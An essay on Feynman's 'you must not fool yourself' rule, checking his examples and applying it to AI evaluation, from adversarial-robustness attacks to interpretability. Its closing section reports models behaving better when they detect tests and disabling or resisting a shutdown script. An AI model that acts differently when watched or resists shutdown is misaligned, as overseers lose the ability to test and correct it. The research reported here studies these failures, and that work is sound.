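# Feynman's "You Must Not Fool Yourself" and Its Use in AI Evaluation

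## What Feynman said in 1974 and what he meant

"You must not fool yourself" is a rule of scientific conduct from *Cargo Cult Science*, the 1974 commencement address that the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Richard Feynman gave at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where he taught. It concerns the errors researchers make in good faith when they want a result and so fail to examine it closely. Scientists in many fields quote the rule. People who test artificial intelligence systems also use it, because their tests can easily produce misleading numbers that everyone involved sincerely believes.

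The first principle, Feynman told the graduates, is "that you must not fool yourself", and he warned them that "you are the easiest person to fool". Caltech's magazine *Engineering and Science* printed the address in June 1974. The line reached a much larger public in 1985, in the last chapter of his bestselling memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!*.

Feynman led up to the line with a short history of science. People had all kinds of ideas, he said, and then they found a method for sorting them, which was to try each one and drop it if it didn't work. He had looked for beliefs that had escaped this test. He had floated in isolation tanks, visited Esalen, a Californian centre for mysticism and massage, and watched Uri Geller, a performer reputed to bend keys by rubbing them, fail to bend one under running water in a hotel bathroom. But respectable work bothered him more, such as research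 on how to teach reading or treat criminals, where he saw plenty of theory and little or no progress. He called this cargo cult science, meaning work that has the outward form of science but lacks its self-critical honesty. He took the name from Pacific islanders who, as he told it, built mock runways and waited for planes.

Feynman called the missing ingredient scientific integrity, and the famous line is the first principle of that integrity, not of science as a whole or of clear thinking in general. This is clear from the sentences just before it, where he regretted that no course he knew of taught the "long history of learning how to not fool ourselves", which he equated with "utter scientific integrity". Teachers just hoped that students would catch on "by osmosis". He also attributed much of these fields' trouble to the difficulty of their subjects and of applying the scientific method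 to them.

Feynman put the self first because, he said, once you have not fooled yourself, it is easy not to fool other scientists, and you need only be "honest in a conventional way after that". Conventional honesty means saying what you believe, so it stops researchers from reporting results they know to be false but not results they wrongly believe. Colleagues may accept those results more readily because the researchers are sincere. Researchers therefore have to check for error earlier, while they are still deciding what to believe.

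Feynman supported the second half of the line, that you are the *easiest* person to fool, with an example rather than an argument. In the measurements of the electron's charge that followed Robert Millikan's, he thought physicists had looked for mistakes mainly in the numbers they did not expect. The journalist Tom Siegfried, who ranked the line first in Science News' *In honor of his centennial, the Top 10 Feynman quotations*, suggested a motive, which is that the truth may not be what you would like it to be or what would be best for you. A simpler reason is that researchers choose which of their own readings to check again, and nobody else is looking at that stage.

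In an earlier talk, *The Value of Science*, Feynman described the freedom to doubt as something scientists had won in a struggle against authority and had a duty to defend. In 1974 he argued that scientists most needed to doubt their own claims.

### The working rules

Feynman gave practical rules for following the principle. The broadest is that researchers should report everything that might make their experiment invalid, not only what they think is right about it. This includes other causes that could explain the result and explanations they have already ruled out. They should say how they ruled those explanations out, so that readers can check. Anyone who advertises a theory must also list the facts that disagree with it alongside those that agree. The purpose is to give other people what they need to judge the work.

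He contrasted the rule with an advertisement he had heard the night before, which claimed that Wesson Oil, an American cooking oil, doesn't soak through food. The claim was true, but at a certain temperature no oil soaks through food, and at another temperature they all do, including Wesson. The advertisement implied, without support, that Wesson was better than other oils. Feynman objected to "the implication which has been conveyed, not the fact", which is why he set integrity on a different level from not lying. This demanding standard makes researchers responsible for what a reasonable reader will conclude as well as for what they wrote.

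Feynman's second rule was that a finished theory should make "something else come out right, in addition" to the facts it was built to explain. Its fit with those facts is weak evidence, because the theorist designed it to match them. A theory that merely restates its starting material will usually fail this requirement, but the theorist may not notice without testing it on something new, since it fits the known facts as well as a better theory would.

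Feynman also said that if you have made up your mind to test a theory, you should decide to publish whichever way the result comes out. His example, again from advertising, was a company that announces its cigarette is low in nicotine, lets people think it is therefore good for them, and doesn't mention the tars. In such cases, he said, "publication probability depends upon the answer". To see the effect in research, suppose twenty laboratories test a remedy that does nothing, each with a method that gives a false positive one time in twenty. On average, one of them will find an effect. If only that laboratory publishes, readers see a remedy that has passed every published test, even though every sentence in the paper may be true.

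The rule about repeating earlier work came from a conversation at Cornell University, where Feynman taught before moving to Caltech. A psychology student told him that other researchers had found that rats did something, A, under circumstances X. She wanted to see whether they would still do A under circumstances Y. Feynman told her to repeat the original experiment in her own laboratory first, and to change X to Y only after she had got A herself. Otherwise she would be changing both the circumstances and the laboratory, with its different animals, equipment and handling. If her rats then failed to do A, she could not tell which change was responsible. The student was delighted, but her professor forbade it, saying that somebody had already done the experiment and she would be wasting time.

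Feynman saw the same fault in physics. An experimenter at the National Accelerator Laboratory (now Fermilab) needed to compare his results for deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, with results for light hydrogen. He took the light hydrogen results from someone else's experiment on different apparatus, because he could not get accelerator time for a run that would not yield anything new. Feynman had only heard of this case, and he admitted that he did not remember the rat experiment in detail, so neither story is good evidence about what happened in those laboratories. His reasoning still holds, because a comparison across two set-ups measures the difference between the set-ups along with whatever the researcher meant to measure.

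His last example was the research on extrasensory perception (ESP) by J. B. Rhine, the best-known American parapsychologist, and others. Feynman said, without giving figures, that as these researchers answered criticism by improving their techniques, the effects gradually shrank until they disappeared. A real effect should survive better controls, so one that fades as the controls tighten was probably produced by the loose controls. Feynman was most alarmed by the advice of a retiring director of a parapsychology institute, who wanted the field to train only students who had shown that they could get positive results. This is the publication problem again, but at the stage of choosing students. If the effect does not exist, the policy will send away careful students who find nothing and keep those who were lucky or careless, and the next generation of experiments will look better than the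 last.

### Laymen, money and position

Feynman added that scientists, when speaking as scientists, should also not fool the layman. He called this "not essential to the science" but something he "kind of" believed. A friend who worked on cosmology and astronomy was about to go on the radio and wondered how to explain the applications of his work. Feynman told him there weren't any. The friend agreed, but objected that "we won't get support for more research of this kind". Feynman thought this was "kind of dishonest". He said scientists should tell the public what they are doing, and if people then decline to pay for it, that is their decision.

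The story doesn't quite fit his claim that honesty comes easily to those who have not fooled themselves. The astronomer had not fooled himself about the applications of his work, but he was still tempted by money. Feynman's claim covered only *other scientists*, who know the subject and can repeat the work, whereas a radio audience can do neither. That may be why he thought he should mention the layman separately.

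Feynman had a similar worry about government advice. He imagined a senator asking a scientist whether to drill a hole in the senator's state, when the scientist thinks another state would be better. If officials publish the answer only when they like it, the scientist is not giving scientific advice. "You're being used," Feynman said. The adviser may have done everything right, but officials then choose which advice to publish. Feynman blamed the accelerator's managers in the same way. He said they were so anxious for new results, which would bring in money and good publicity, that they were "destroying—possibly—the value of the experiments themselves".

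Feynman had said earlier in the address that the truth will come out because other experimenters will repeat your experiment and find out whether you were right. In these cases, however, the Cornell professor refused to let a student repeat an experiment, and the laboratory would not give time to a run that wouldn't produce a new result. Researchers can fool themselves for a long time in a place where nobody gets credit for checking.

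Feynman closed by wishing the graduates the good luck to be somewhere they were free to keep their integrity, where the need to hold a position or find financial support would not force them to lose it. He had just lectured them on discipline, and wishing them luck suggests that he did not think discipline would always be enough. An editor's note above the reprint of his address in a later anthology also mentions such pressures, naming peer pressure and "glowering funding agencies". Feynman made the point again after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, this time about NASA, where far more was at stake. He told the agency that reality must come before public relations, "for nature cannot be fooled". That sentence is eighth on the Science News list.

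### Versions of the address and of the line

The Marginalian's *Cargo Cult Science*, a 2012 post on a literary website, states without giving a source that nobody recorded the talk. If that is right, the magazine text, on pages 10 to 13 of volume 37, number 7, is as close as a reader can get to what the graduates heard. A transcription on an Iowa State University site, which appears to follow the 1985 book, differs from the magazine text in several places. It has a longer story about the baths at Esalen, leaves out the mention of cigarettes, and moves the Cornell conversation from "about 1935" to "about 1947". The later date must be nearer the truth, since Feynman was a teenager in 1935 and joined Cornell only after the Second World War. The anthology *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out* (Feynman and Robbins, 1999) reprinted the address with the cigarettes and the 1935 date restored. The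 line about not fooling yourself has the same wording in all three versions.

Outside these texts, the wording varies. WIST (2008), a quotations website, adds "Science is a way of trying not to fool yourself" before the familiar sentence and credits both to a lecture Feynman gave in Italy in 1964, at a symposium on Galileo. The added sentence is not in the 1974 address. The Marginalian's *Richard Feynman on the Role of Scientific Culture in Modern Society* (2012) quotes long extracts from the 1964 lecture, on astrology, faith healing and the need to live with uncertainty, but neither sentence is in them. Extracts cannot rule out the attribution, but nothing found so far supports it. The 1999 anthology contains both the 1964 lecture and the 1974 address, and the two dates differ by one digit, so a copying mistake is a fair guess.

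Quotewise, another such site, gives no source for a version that begins "The first person you should be careful not to fool is yourself", or for a separate entry that reads "Science is what we have learned about how to keep from fooling ourselves". The second may be a loose memory of the 1974 address, in which Feynman says that scientists have learned from experience how to handle some of the ways they fool themselves. No original has turned up for either.

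### Terms for testing AI systems

An *evaluation* is a test meant to show what an AI system can do or how it fails. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. *Training data* are the examples, such as text, images or worked problems, from which a system learns. A *test set* is a collection of examples that developers use only for scoring. A system can do well on examples from its training data just by memorising them, so developers test it on others, much as Feynman wanted a theory to get something right beyond the facts that suggested it.

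## Feynman's own examples, checked by his readers

Feynman gave no references for his examples, which made them hard to check. Some of the most persistent readers who tried were members of LessWrong, a web forum at the centre of the rationalist community, which studies how to reason well. In a 2010 discussion about unreliable research, one member recommended the address as a lecture on how to design experiments. Another, writing as Costanza, loved it but could not trace its story about a "Mr. Young" and his rats, and asked who he was and whether anyone had cited him since 1974. In a separate discussion, a member quoted the same story and concluded that Feynman saw psychologists who trusted an idealised maze as the cargo cultists. These members used the address for its lesson about experiments rather than its famous line.

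### The rats and the third door

Feynman said that in 1937 a man named Young built a long corridor with doors down both sides. Rats entered through the doors on one side and found food behind a door on the other. Young wanted to train them to go to the third door down from wherever they started, but they went straight to the door where the food had been the time before.

Young had made the corridor very uniform, so the rats must have been recognizing that door by something he had missed. He painted the doors so that their surfaces had exactly the same texture, but the rats could still tell which door it was. He thought they might be smelling the food, so he used chemicals to change the smell after each run, but they could still tell. Next he thought they might be using the lights and the layout of the laboratory, as a person would, so he covered the corridor. That didn't work either. He finally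 found that they could tell by the way the floor sounded as they ran over it. When he set the corridor in sand, this cue disappeared too, and the rats finally had to learn which door was third. Whenever he dropped one of these precautions, they could tell again.

The sound of the floor was an *unintended cue*, information that lets a subject pass a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. It spoiled the training in Young's corridor, because a rat that recognises the correct door does not need to work out which door is third. In an ordinary maze it would do more harm, because the rat would reach the food and the experimenter would credit it with learning the route. Young could not know in advance how many cues there were. If he had stopped after controlling for paint and smell, he might have reported that rats have a remarkable sense of place.

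Feynman called this an "A-Number-1 experiment" because it showed what experimenters must control to learn anything from a rat in a maze. He said he looked up the later research and found that nobody referred to Young or used his precautions.

### The search for Mr. Young

Two years after Costanza asked the question, nobody had answered it, even though Feynman had given a surname, a year and a description of the apparatus. About two years after that, the writer Gwern Branwen looked for the paper, expecting to find it in seconds, and found nothing. Branwen's *Feynman's Maze-Running Story* describes the whole search.

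The obvious candidate for Feynman's "Mr. Young" was Paul Thomas Young, a well-known animal psychologist at the University of Illinois. He had earned his doctorate at Cornell, but that was in 1918, long before Feynman arrived, and by 1937 he was too senior to be described as an overlooked "Mr. Young". LessWrong members went through his publications and found many studies of rats' food preferences, but none that used a corridor set in sand.

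Frederic Bush found the answer in April 2023. He saw the puzzle on Branwen's list of open questions and searched for rats, sand and mazes, leaving out the name. This turned up Quin Curtis's University of Michigan thesis on "floor cues" and a 1935 textbook by Norman Maier and Theodore Schneirla that described Curtis's earlier work. Usable scans of both had appeared online only in 2019.

Curtis worked under John Shepard, who had studied maze learning in rats for many years. Shepard's rats had mastered mazes of up to 29 units, and he suspected that their footsteps sounded different on different parts of the floor. In a 1929 paper about a page long, he reported that rubber flooring and exchanged floor sections confused them. Curtis covered the building's concrete floor with an inch and a half of sand, and the rats did substantially worse. A later Michigan study varied the starting point, so that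 a rat had to run two, three or four units before reaching the food. This is close to the task Feynman described, in which rats had to go to the third door from wherever they started.

Branwen concludes that Mr. Young was probably Curtis. The evidence is circumstantial, but Feynman had several chances to hear of the work. He could have read the textbook, he worked at Cornell some years after Curtis did, and he lectured at Michigan in the late 1940s.

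If the identification is correct, Feynman got the substance right. The rats used the floor, sand weakened the cue, and hardly anyone cited the work. Branwen found one citation of Curtis's 1931 thesis, in a 1948 review whose author had not seen the original. Feynman probably got the name wrong, perhaps by confusing Curtis with the better-known Young, and his date was off by about a year.

Feynman was less fair to the psychologists, some of whom did try to remove stray cues from their experiments, whether or not they had heard of Curtis. Psychologists had been arguing about which senses rats use in mazes since at least 1908. Around 1930 one of them, Hunter, machined a maze carefully and washed it daily to remove cues, and found that blinded rats without whiskers could still learn it. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who helped in B. F. Skinner's Harvard laboratory as a student in the 1940s,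 recalled that Skinner had by then enclosed his experiments in boxes that kept out light and sound. According to laboratory folklore, he did this because someone had found rats steering by distant cues such as the ceiling.

Other researchers could hardly cite Shepard's work on floor cues, because he published almost none of it. He was a perfectionist who kept thinking of new mazes to run, and his head of department did not press him to publish. The department promoted mostly its own people and had little to do with outsiders. In 1945 the university brought in a new head from Yale, and Shepard soon retired, intending to write everything up. He submitted a monograph in 1959, but the editor rejected it, saying that psychologists had long known about floor cues. After Shepard died in 1965, former students found nothing publishable in his last drafts. Much of the fault for the neglect of this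 research lay with Shepard's laboratory, which did not follow Feynman's rule about publishing, though Feynman blamed the readers.

### Did the electron's charge creep upwards?

Feynman's best-known example was Robert Millikan's measurement of the charge of the electron. Millikan timed tiny charged drops of oil as they moved through air between two metal plates, with and without a voltage. To calculate the charge from their speed, he needed the viscosity of air, which is its resistance to flow. The calculated charge varies as the viscosity to the power 3/2, so a viscosity 0.4 per cent too low makes the charge about 0.6 per cent too low, which is roughly the size of Millikan's error. *Introduction to the constants for nonexperts*, published by the US standards institute NIST, traces the error to one of his students, who had made a subtle mistake in measuring the viscosity.

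Feynman said that each measurement of the electron's charge after Millikan's was a little higher than the last, until the results settled at a higher number. He attributed this slow rise to physicists looking harder for errors in results well above Millikan's than in results close to his.

This could happen. Suppose the true value is 106 and the accepted value is 100. Every experiment has small faults, some pushing the result up and others down. A team that gets 108 looks for whatever made its number too high, corrects it, and publishes 104. A team that gets 103 is satisfied and publishes it. Every correction may be genuine, but nobody has looked for the faults that made a number too low, so the published values average less than 106. The next team compares its result with a slightly higher accepted value, and the figure climbs in small steps.

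The published values do not climb like this. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021), a post on a programming website, collects those that its author could trace. The main measurements are these, in units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulomb:

| Year | Physicist | Method | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan | Oil drop | 1.5920 ± 0.0030 |
| 1928 | Wadlund | X-ray | 1.5924 ± 0.0023 |
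| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-ray | 1.5988 ± 0.0048 |
| 1931 | Bearden | X-ray | 1.6031 ± 0.0010 |
| 1935 | Bearden | X-ray | 1.6023 ± 0.0002 |
| 1936 | Kellström | Oil drop | 1.6071 ± 0.0037 |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg | Oil drop | 1.5850 ± 0.0027 |
| 1939 | Dunnington | X-ray | 1.6019 ± 0.0001 |

The modern value is 1.6022. Measurements rose from Millikan's figure to slightly above the modern one between 1928 and 1931, and of the two oil-drop results from 1936, one was too high and the other too low. The list is incomplete, with nothing between 1917 and 1928, but it doesn't show a long series of slightly larger numbers. Wadlund's result is the most likely case of the bias Feynman described. His new method did not depend on the viscosity of air, yet he got 4.774 in the units of the time, the same value SciPython's data file gives for Millikan. The match could be due to one-sided checking or luck.

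Physicists also discussed the conflict openly. DavePhD, a contributor to the question-and-answer site Skeptics Stack Exchange, rejects Feynman's account and quotes a 1935 review that compared Millikan's value with the X-ray value, which differed from it by more than 7 parts in 1,000. The disagreement attracted people to the subject, including the physicist who wrote Physics Today's *Pilgrims' progress in search of the fundamental constants* (1965). But the review also gives Feynman some support. In 1929 physicists generally took Millikan's value to be accurate to 1 part in 1,000, and they corrected it for tiny differences in electrical units while it was wrong by about 6 parts in 1,000. The reviewer attributed this to Millikan's authority.

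Physicists discovered the error in Millikan's value by measuring the electron's charge another way. They used X-rays to find the spacing of atoms in a crystal such as rock salt, and from that and the crystal's density they calculated *N*, the number of atoms in a mole. By electrolysis they measured *F*, the charge needed to deposit a mole of a substance whose atoms each carry one unit of charge. Since *F* = *Ne*, dividing *F* by *N* gives the electron's charge, *e*, without using the viscosity of air. NIST notes that when physicists then reworked Millikan's data with the correct viscosity, they got the new value too. Repeating his experiment with the same figure for viscosity would not have revealed the error.

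Published values cannot show which readings physicists threw away, so some physicists may have done what Feynman described. But he inferred this from a slow climb in the values, and the known measurements contain no such climb.

### Whether physicists are cured

Feynman told the graduates that physicists had learned these tricks and "now we don't have that kind of a disease". The best evidence on this is *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, first published in 1986), which examined how well physicists judge their own errors. It used an index that counts how often a new result falls more than 2.3 standard deviations from an old one, based on the uncertainty reported with the old result. If those reported uncertainties were right, much more precise later results should fall that far away only about one time in fifty, but they often did.

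One of their cases, from just before Feynman's address, concerns CP violation, a slight difference in how matter and antimatter behave. Six measurements of its size before 1973 agreed reasonably well. More accurate measurements since then have differed from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations, and Henrion and Fischhoff report that nothing in the experimental procedures explains the gap. This pattern would appear if each team stopped checking once its result matched the others, but also if all six shared an unnoticed error.

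Measurements of other constants suggest overconfidence more than imitation. In SciPython's list, the electron's charge from a 1951 review differs from the modern value by about fourteen times the review's margin of error. NIST (2021) reported that sixteen measurements of Newton's gravitational constant, made over 40 years, disagreed. This is evidence against the imitation Feynman described, because physicists who steered towards an accepted value would agree too closely. It does suggest that some of the measurements had larger errors than the physicists estimated.

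After many announced discoveries failed to hold up, particle physicists came to apply a stricter rule, taking a discovery seriously only if chance alone would produce it about as rarely as a reading five standard deviations from the mean. This rule protects them against flukes but not against one-sided correction, which can shift a result even when chance plays no part.

Feynman himself acted as if his colleagues could still fool themselves. According to his biographer James Gleick, when a Caltech experimenter told him about a heavily corrected result, he would ask how the experimenter had decided when to stop correcting, and whether the experimenter had made that decision before seeing how it would affect the answer. If so, the answer could not have influenced the decision.

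### The islanders

The story that gave the address its title is the least accurate of the three. The blogger Ken Shirriff (2025) compared it with anthropologists' reports in *It's time to abandon the cargo cult metaphor*. Anthropologists use the term "cargo cult" for religious movements in Melanesia, in the south-west Pacific, whose prophets promised that ancestors or God would bring goods and often that white rule would end. Reports of these movements go back to 1919, long before the wartime airfields. Followers expected ships more often than planes and drew heavily on Christian teaching. In 1943 a patrol found a bamboo "wireless house" with a rope aerial, where villagers hoped to hear of the return of Jesus, who they believed would give them weapons to overthrow the whites.

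Shirriff objects that the usual story makes a joke of people who were living under harsh colonial governments. Officials jailed the movements' leaders, and some followers, expecting the cargo, killed their pigs and abandoned their gardens, then went hungry. He also finds the label "cargo cult" too vague to be useful. Programmers apply it to code that works although nobody understands why, whereas Feynman applied it to science that doesn't work.

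Shirriff suspects that Feynman got his image of cargo cults from *Mondo Cane*, a sensational 1962 Italian film that shows a bamboo control tower and a torchlit runway. Shirriff thinks the filmmakers staged these scenes. A Los Angeles cinema 11 miles from Caltech showed the film two months before Feynman's address, though Shirriff cannot prove that Feynman went. Feynman had other possible sources, two of which the historian David Aubin cites in *Is Small Science Cargo Cult?* (2025). A 1959 article in *Scientific American* described islanders preparing airfields for magic planes from "Rusefel", or President Roosevelt. In a 1961 article, Hunter Dupree described bamboo antennas and used "cargo cult" for the public's awe of technology, thirteen years before Feynman applied the term to bad research. Feynman's runways and antennas therefore had some basis in fact, but he presented a small part of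 these movements as if it were the whole.

The statisticians Megan Higgs and Andrew Gelman dislike the label for a different reason. In *Interrogating the "Cargo Cult Science" Metaphor* (2025), they argue that it shifts criticism from a field's methods to the people who use them. Honesty would not have closed the technological gap between the islanders and the Allied forces, and honest researchers will get nowhere if their measurements are poor or the effects they study are not real. Higgs and Gelman want better design, better measurement and statistical models that fit the science. They say that merely telling people to improve their statistical tests is like advising the islanders on the shape of their headphones. Gelman adds, in *Freakonomics, Nudge, etc.*, that the islanders were cut off from Western society, whereas many people who produce junk science are well connected in science and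 the media.

Some readers replied to Gelman that Feynman had accused scientists, not islanders, of lacking integrity. The address supports this reading. Feynman said it would be hard to explain to the islanders how to "get some wealth in their system", and that improving the shape of the earphones would not achieve this. He found integrity missing from the science. Gelman allowed that the readers might be right about Feynman's intentions, but said he and Higgs were more concerned with how people use the term today.

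### Which mistakes matter

Most of these errors don't weaken the principle, which doesn't depend on whether the experimenter was called Young or Curtis, or whether the islanders waited for planes or ships. Measurements of the electron's charge did not climb as Feynman described, so he loses his evidence about Millikan's successors, but it is still reasonable to expect researchers to look harder at results they dislike. The errors have also lost Feynman some trust. One reader remembered spending hours in high school looking for the rat study, deciding that it did not exist, and becoming more sceptical of Feynman's claims in general.

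Feynman's claim that physicists no longer have the "disease" is more damaging, because it conflicts with his own principle. If you are the easiest person to fool, you should be especially reluctant to declare your own profession free of it, and the record of measurements of the physical constants does not justify his confidence.

The histories behind Feynman's examples also show that the principle is not enough. Shepard had not fooled himself about his rats, but because he published so little, other psychologists could go on fooling themselves about theirs. Higgs and Gelman are right that design and measurement matter as well as character. Curtis needed sand as well as honesty. Physicists could have checked Millikan's work with complete integrity and still missed the error until somebody used another method to measure the charge or the viscosity of air.

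## AI researchers who turn the line on their own results

AI researchers who study adversarial examples have had good reason to quote Feynman, because other people soon broke most of the defences their field published. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err. In a typical experiment, an attacker takes a photograph that a model labels correctly and changes each pixel's brightness by at most a few per cent. A person sees no difference, but the model now mislabels it. A *defence* is any change to the model or its training meant to prevent this. Defences matter wherever somebody gains from the mistake, as a spammer does when a filter lets a message through.

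In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise researchers on how to test a defence. The nine authors include some known for breaking defences and others who had designed them. Under the heading "Skepticism of Results", they quote Feynman's line as "the first principle [of research] is that you must not fool yourself". Their bracketed addition widens his principle a little, since he was speaking of scientific integrity, but like him they are advising people who are judging their own work. They add that the principle is "never more true" than in security evaluation.

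### Why a failed attack proves so little

Someone who has worked hard on a defence will easily assume it works, especially once the standard attacks have failed to break it. Carlini and colleagues write that its designers must then "completely switch their frame of mind" and try as hard as they can to show that it is ineffective.

This is harder than measuring ordinary accuracy, which is an average. To find out how often a model labels photographs correctly, a researcher tries it on a few thousand and counts. Robustness depends on the worst case. For each photograph *x*, the researcher wants the largest error the model makes on any altered version *x′* that is close enough to the original:

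max *L*(*x′*), over all *x′* with *D*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *ε*

Here *L* measures the model's error, *D* measures how far the altered picture is from the original, and *ε* is the largest change the attacker may make. There are usually too many altered versions to try them all, so researchers run an attack, a program that searches for versions that cause large errors. The search may miss the worst version but can't find one that exceeds it, so a weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is, but never weaker.

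An attacker also has an easier job than a defender, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) pointed out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, because the attacker needs only one way past a defence, while the defender must show that there is none. When an attack fails, either the defence is strong or the attack is weak, and the score is the same in both cases. The person deciding which is true has usually designed the defence, chosen the attack and decided when to stop, and would much prefer to conclude that the defence is strong.

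Carlini and colleagues use a simple example to show that a clean test can be weak evidence that a system has no faults. Suppose a system fails once in a billion times, and a researcher tests it at random a million times. The chance that every trial goes well is (1 − 10⁻⁹) to the power of a million, or about 0.9990005, so the researcher has just under a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing even one failure. Without a failure, the results look the same as those of a system with no faults. The researcher would need about 693 million trials to have an even chance of catching the fault.

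Carlini and colleagues recommend testing with deliberate attacks even to people who expect no attackers and just want to know how badly a system can behave, because a good attack actively searches for failures. If a powerful attacker tries to make the system fail and cannot, it probably won't fail by chance either.

### The defences of 2018

Repeated failures of published defences prompted the advice. In the slides for a talk on their work, Athalye and colleagues counted 13 defence papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They examined the nine that claimed, without mathematical proof, that their defences could withstand an attacker who knows everything about the model. The team broke six of these defences completely and one partly. They kept to the limits that each paper had set for the attacker, so its designers could not call the attack unfair.

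All seven defences had the same weakness. They kept the standard attacks from finding adversarial examples, but the examples still existed. The attacks calculated which small change to a picture would most increase the model's error, made that change, and repeated. The defences made this calculation useless or misleading, in some cases without their designers intending it.

The two remaining defences used models trained on adversarial examples. The attacks reduced these models' accuracy too, to 47 and 15 per cent, but Athalye and colleagues found that the 47 per cent was consistent with what Aleksander Mądry and his colleagues had claimed for their defence. Mądry's team had already run every check for hidden weaknesses that Athalye and colleagues list. One check removes the limit on how much an attacker can alter a picture. The attacker can then turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog,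 so every model should fail, and if the attack still doesn't succeed, something is wrong with the attack. A single case cannot show that careful checking leads to better defences.

### Adaptive attacks

The main remedy is the *adaptive attack*, which is designed to defeat the particular defence being tested. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, explained the need for it with a simple cipher. If a code shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, an attacker can break it by shifting them back 13. The designer might then shift the letters 14 places instead. The new code defeats every earlier attack, but it is no more secure, because the attacker can shift the letters back 14. Carlini noted that researchers had already written more than 200 papers on defences, and that well over half of these offered one that worked against existing attacks,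 so another such result would add nothing.

According to the 2018 slides, a defence evaluation exists "to FAIL to show the defense is WRONG". This puts Feynman's rule into practice by allowing researchers to believe in a defence only after they have seriously tried to break it.

Researchers increasingly reported taking this advice. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of defences that their designers had tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team re-examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and got past every one. They had picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not show how often defences fail across the field. They reported on every defence they had selected. The designers of twelve acknowledged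 that the attacks worked, and the designers of the thirteenth did not reply.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. They called the problem "methodological rather than technical". A common mistake was to reuse an attack adapted to an earlier defence without asking what needed to change for the new one. This comes close to what Feynman meant by cargo cult science, because the papers included the expected section on adaptive attacks, but the attacks had not been adapted to the new defence.

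### Planting a known fault

Telling researchers to try harder had therefore not been enough, partly because nobody could tell from a paper how hard its authors had tried. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposed testing the attack itself with a *positive control*, in which researchers plant a known fault to see whether their test can find it.

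Their version, the binarization test, starts with one ordinary picture. The researcher makes two sets of altered copies, some well inside the permitted limit and some right at its edge, then replaces the defended model's last layer with a new one trained to tell the two sets apart. The original picture belongs with the inner set, so every copy at the edge is now a known adversarial example within the permitted limit. The researcher then runs the original attack on this altered model. If the attack cannot find an adversarial example when one certainly exists, its failure against the real defence is little evidence that the defence works. The researcher also runs a random search with about the same number of tries to measure how hard the planted examples are to find.

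Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the evaluations in thirteen published defence papers, and eleven failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, so the test mostly confirmed what people knew. The other two are better evidence because nobody had broken them yet. When the researchers looked more closely, they found serious problems in both evaluations, and stronger attacks then broke both defences. This is the kind of extra success Feynman asked of a theory.

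A failed test does not prove that a defence is bad. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a failure to a mistake in one line of a proof. The theorem may still be true, but the proof gives no reason to believe it. A pass does not prove that a defence is good either, since an attack may find the planted examples and still miss harder ones. Unlike a general call for scepticism, the test can show researchers that they were not sceptical enough, even when they sincerely thought they were.

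These older results mostly concern image classifiers. In 2025–26 much of the attention is on defences for language models, where evaluators still have to work out whether an attack failed because the defence was strong or the attack was weak.

### Interpretability

Researchers in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside AI models, can fool themselves in different ways, because they usually have no correct explanation to compare theirs with. In *Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, an introductory talk, the speaker warned that "it's so, so easy to trick yourself" and to believe a beautiful story about a model that is really doing something boring.

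Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said much the same about research in general in the December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*: "It's really, really easy to fool yourself". He does not quote Feynman, and the phrase is common enough that he may not have been thinking of him, so Nanda's work illustrates the principle but is not evidence of Feynman's influence.

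He applies the point to his own team, which spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many simpler parts in the hope that a person can understand each one. The team measured how accurately they could reconstruct the original activity from these parts, and the error fell. But they wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the post behind the talk, that they could not tell what a smaller but still substantial error meant for the tool's usefulness.

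The team learned more when it tried to use sparse autoencoders for a practical task. It had predicted that a classifier built from their features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and this was largely false. Simpler methods did better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, though sparse autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. The team cut back its work on them and published the reasons. A longtime critic of the approach thanked Nanda, saying that "most people pivot quietly", but added that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. If the critic was right, outsiders saw the problem before the researchers did, as Feynman's line would lead one to expect.

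Nanda's remedy is the *proxy task*, an objective task that stands in for a larger goal and on which a method can clearly succeed or fail. His team at Google DeepMind describe it as "empirical feedback that stops you fooling yourself". Their favourite example comes from the AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 per cent for misaligned behaviour on the company's tests. Signs that a conversation was a test had become an unintended cue, like the sound of the floor in the rat maze, and the model behaved better when it detected them. Anthropic's researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed between prompts about being tested and prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference from the model's activity. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. In a footnote, Nanda's team say the subtraction itself might have caused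 some of the bad behaviour. They don't think it did, but they say researchers should check.

In another of their cases, models solving maths problems in a test environment sometimes disabled the script that would shut them down. The team read the written reasoning of one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and suspected that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the instructions to say that shutdown came first, it always complied. Confusion, the boring explanation, was right for Gemini, but another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instructions.

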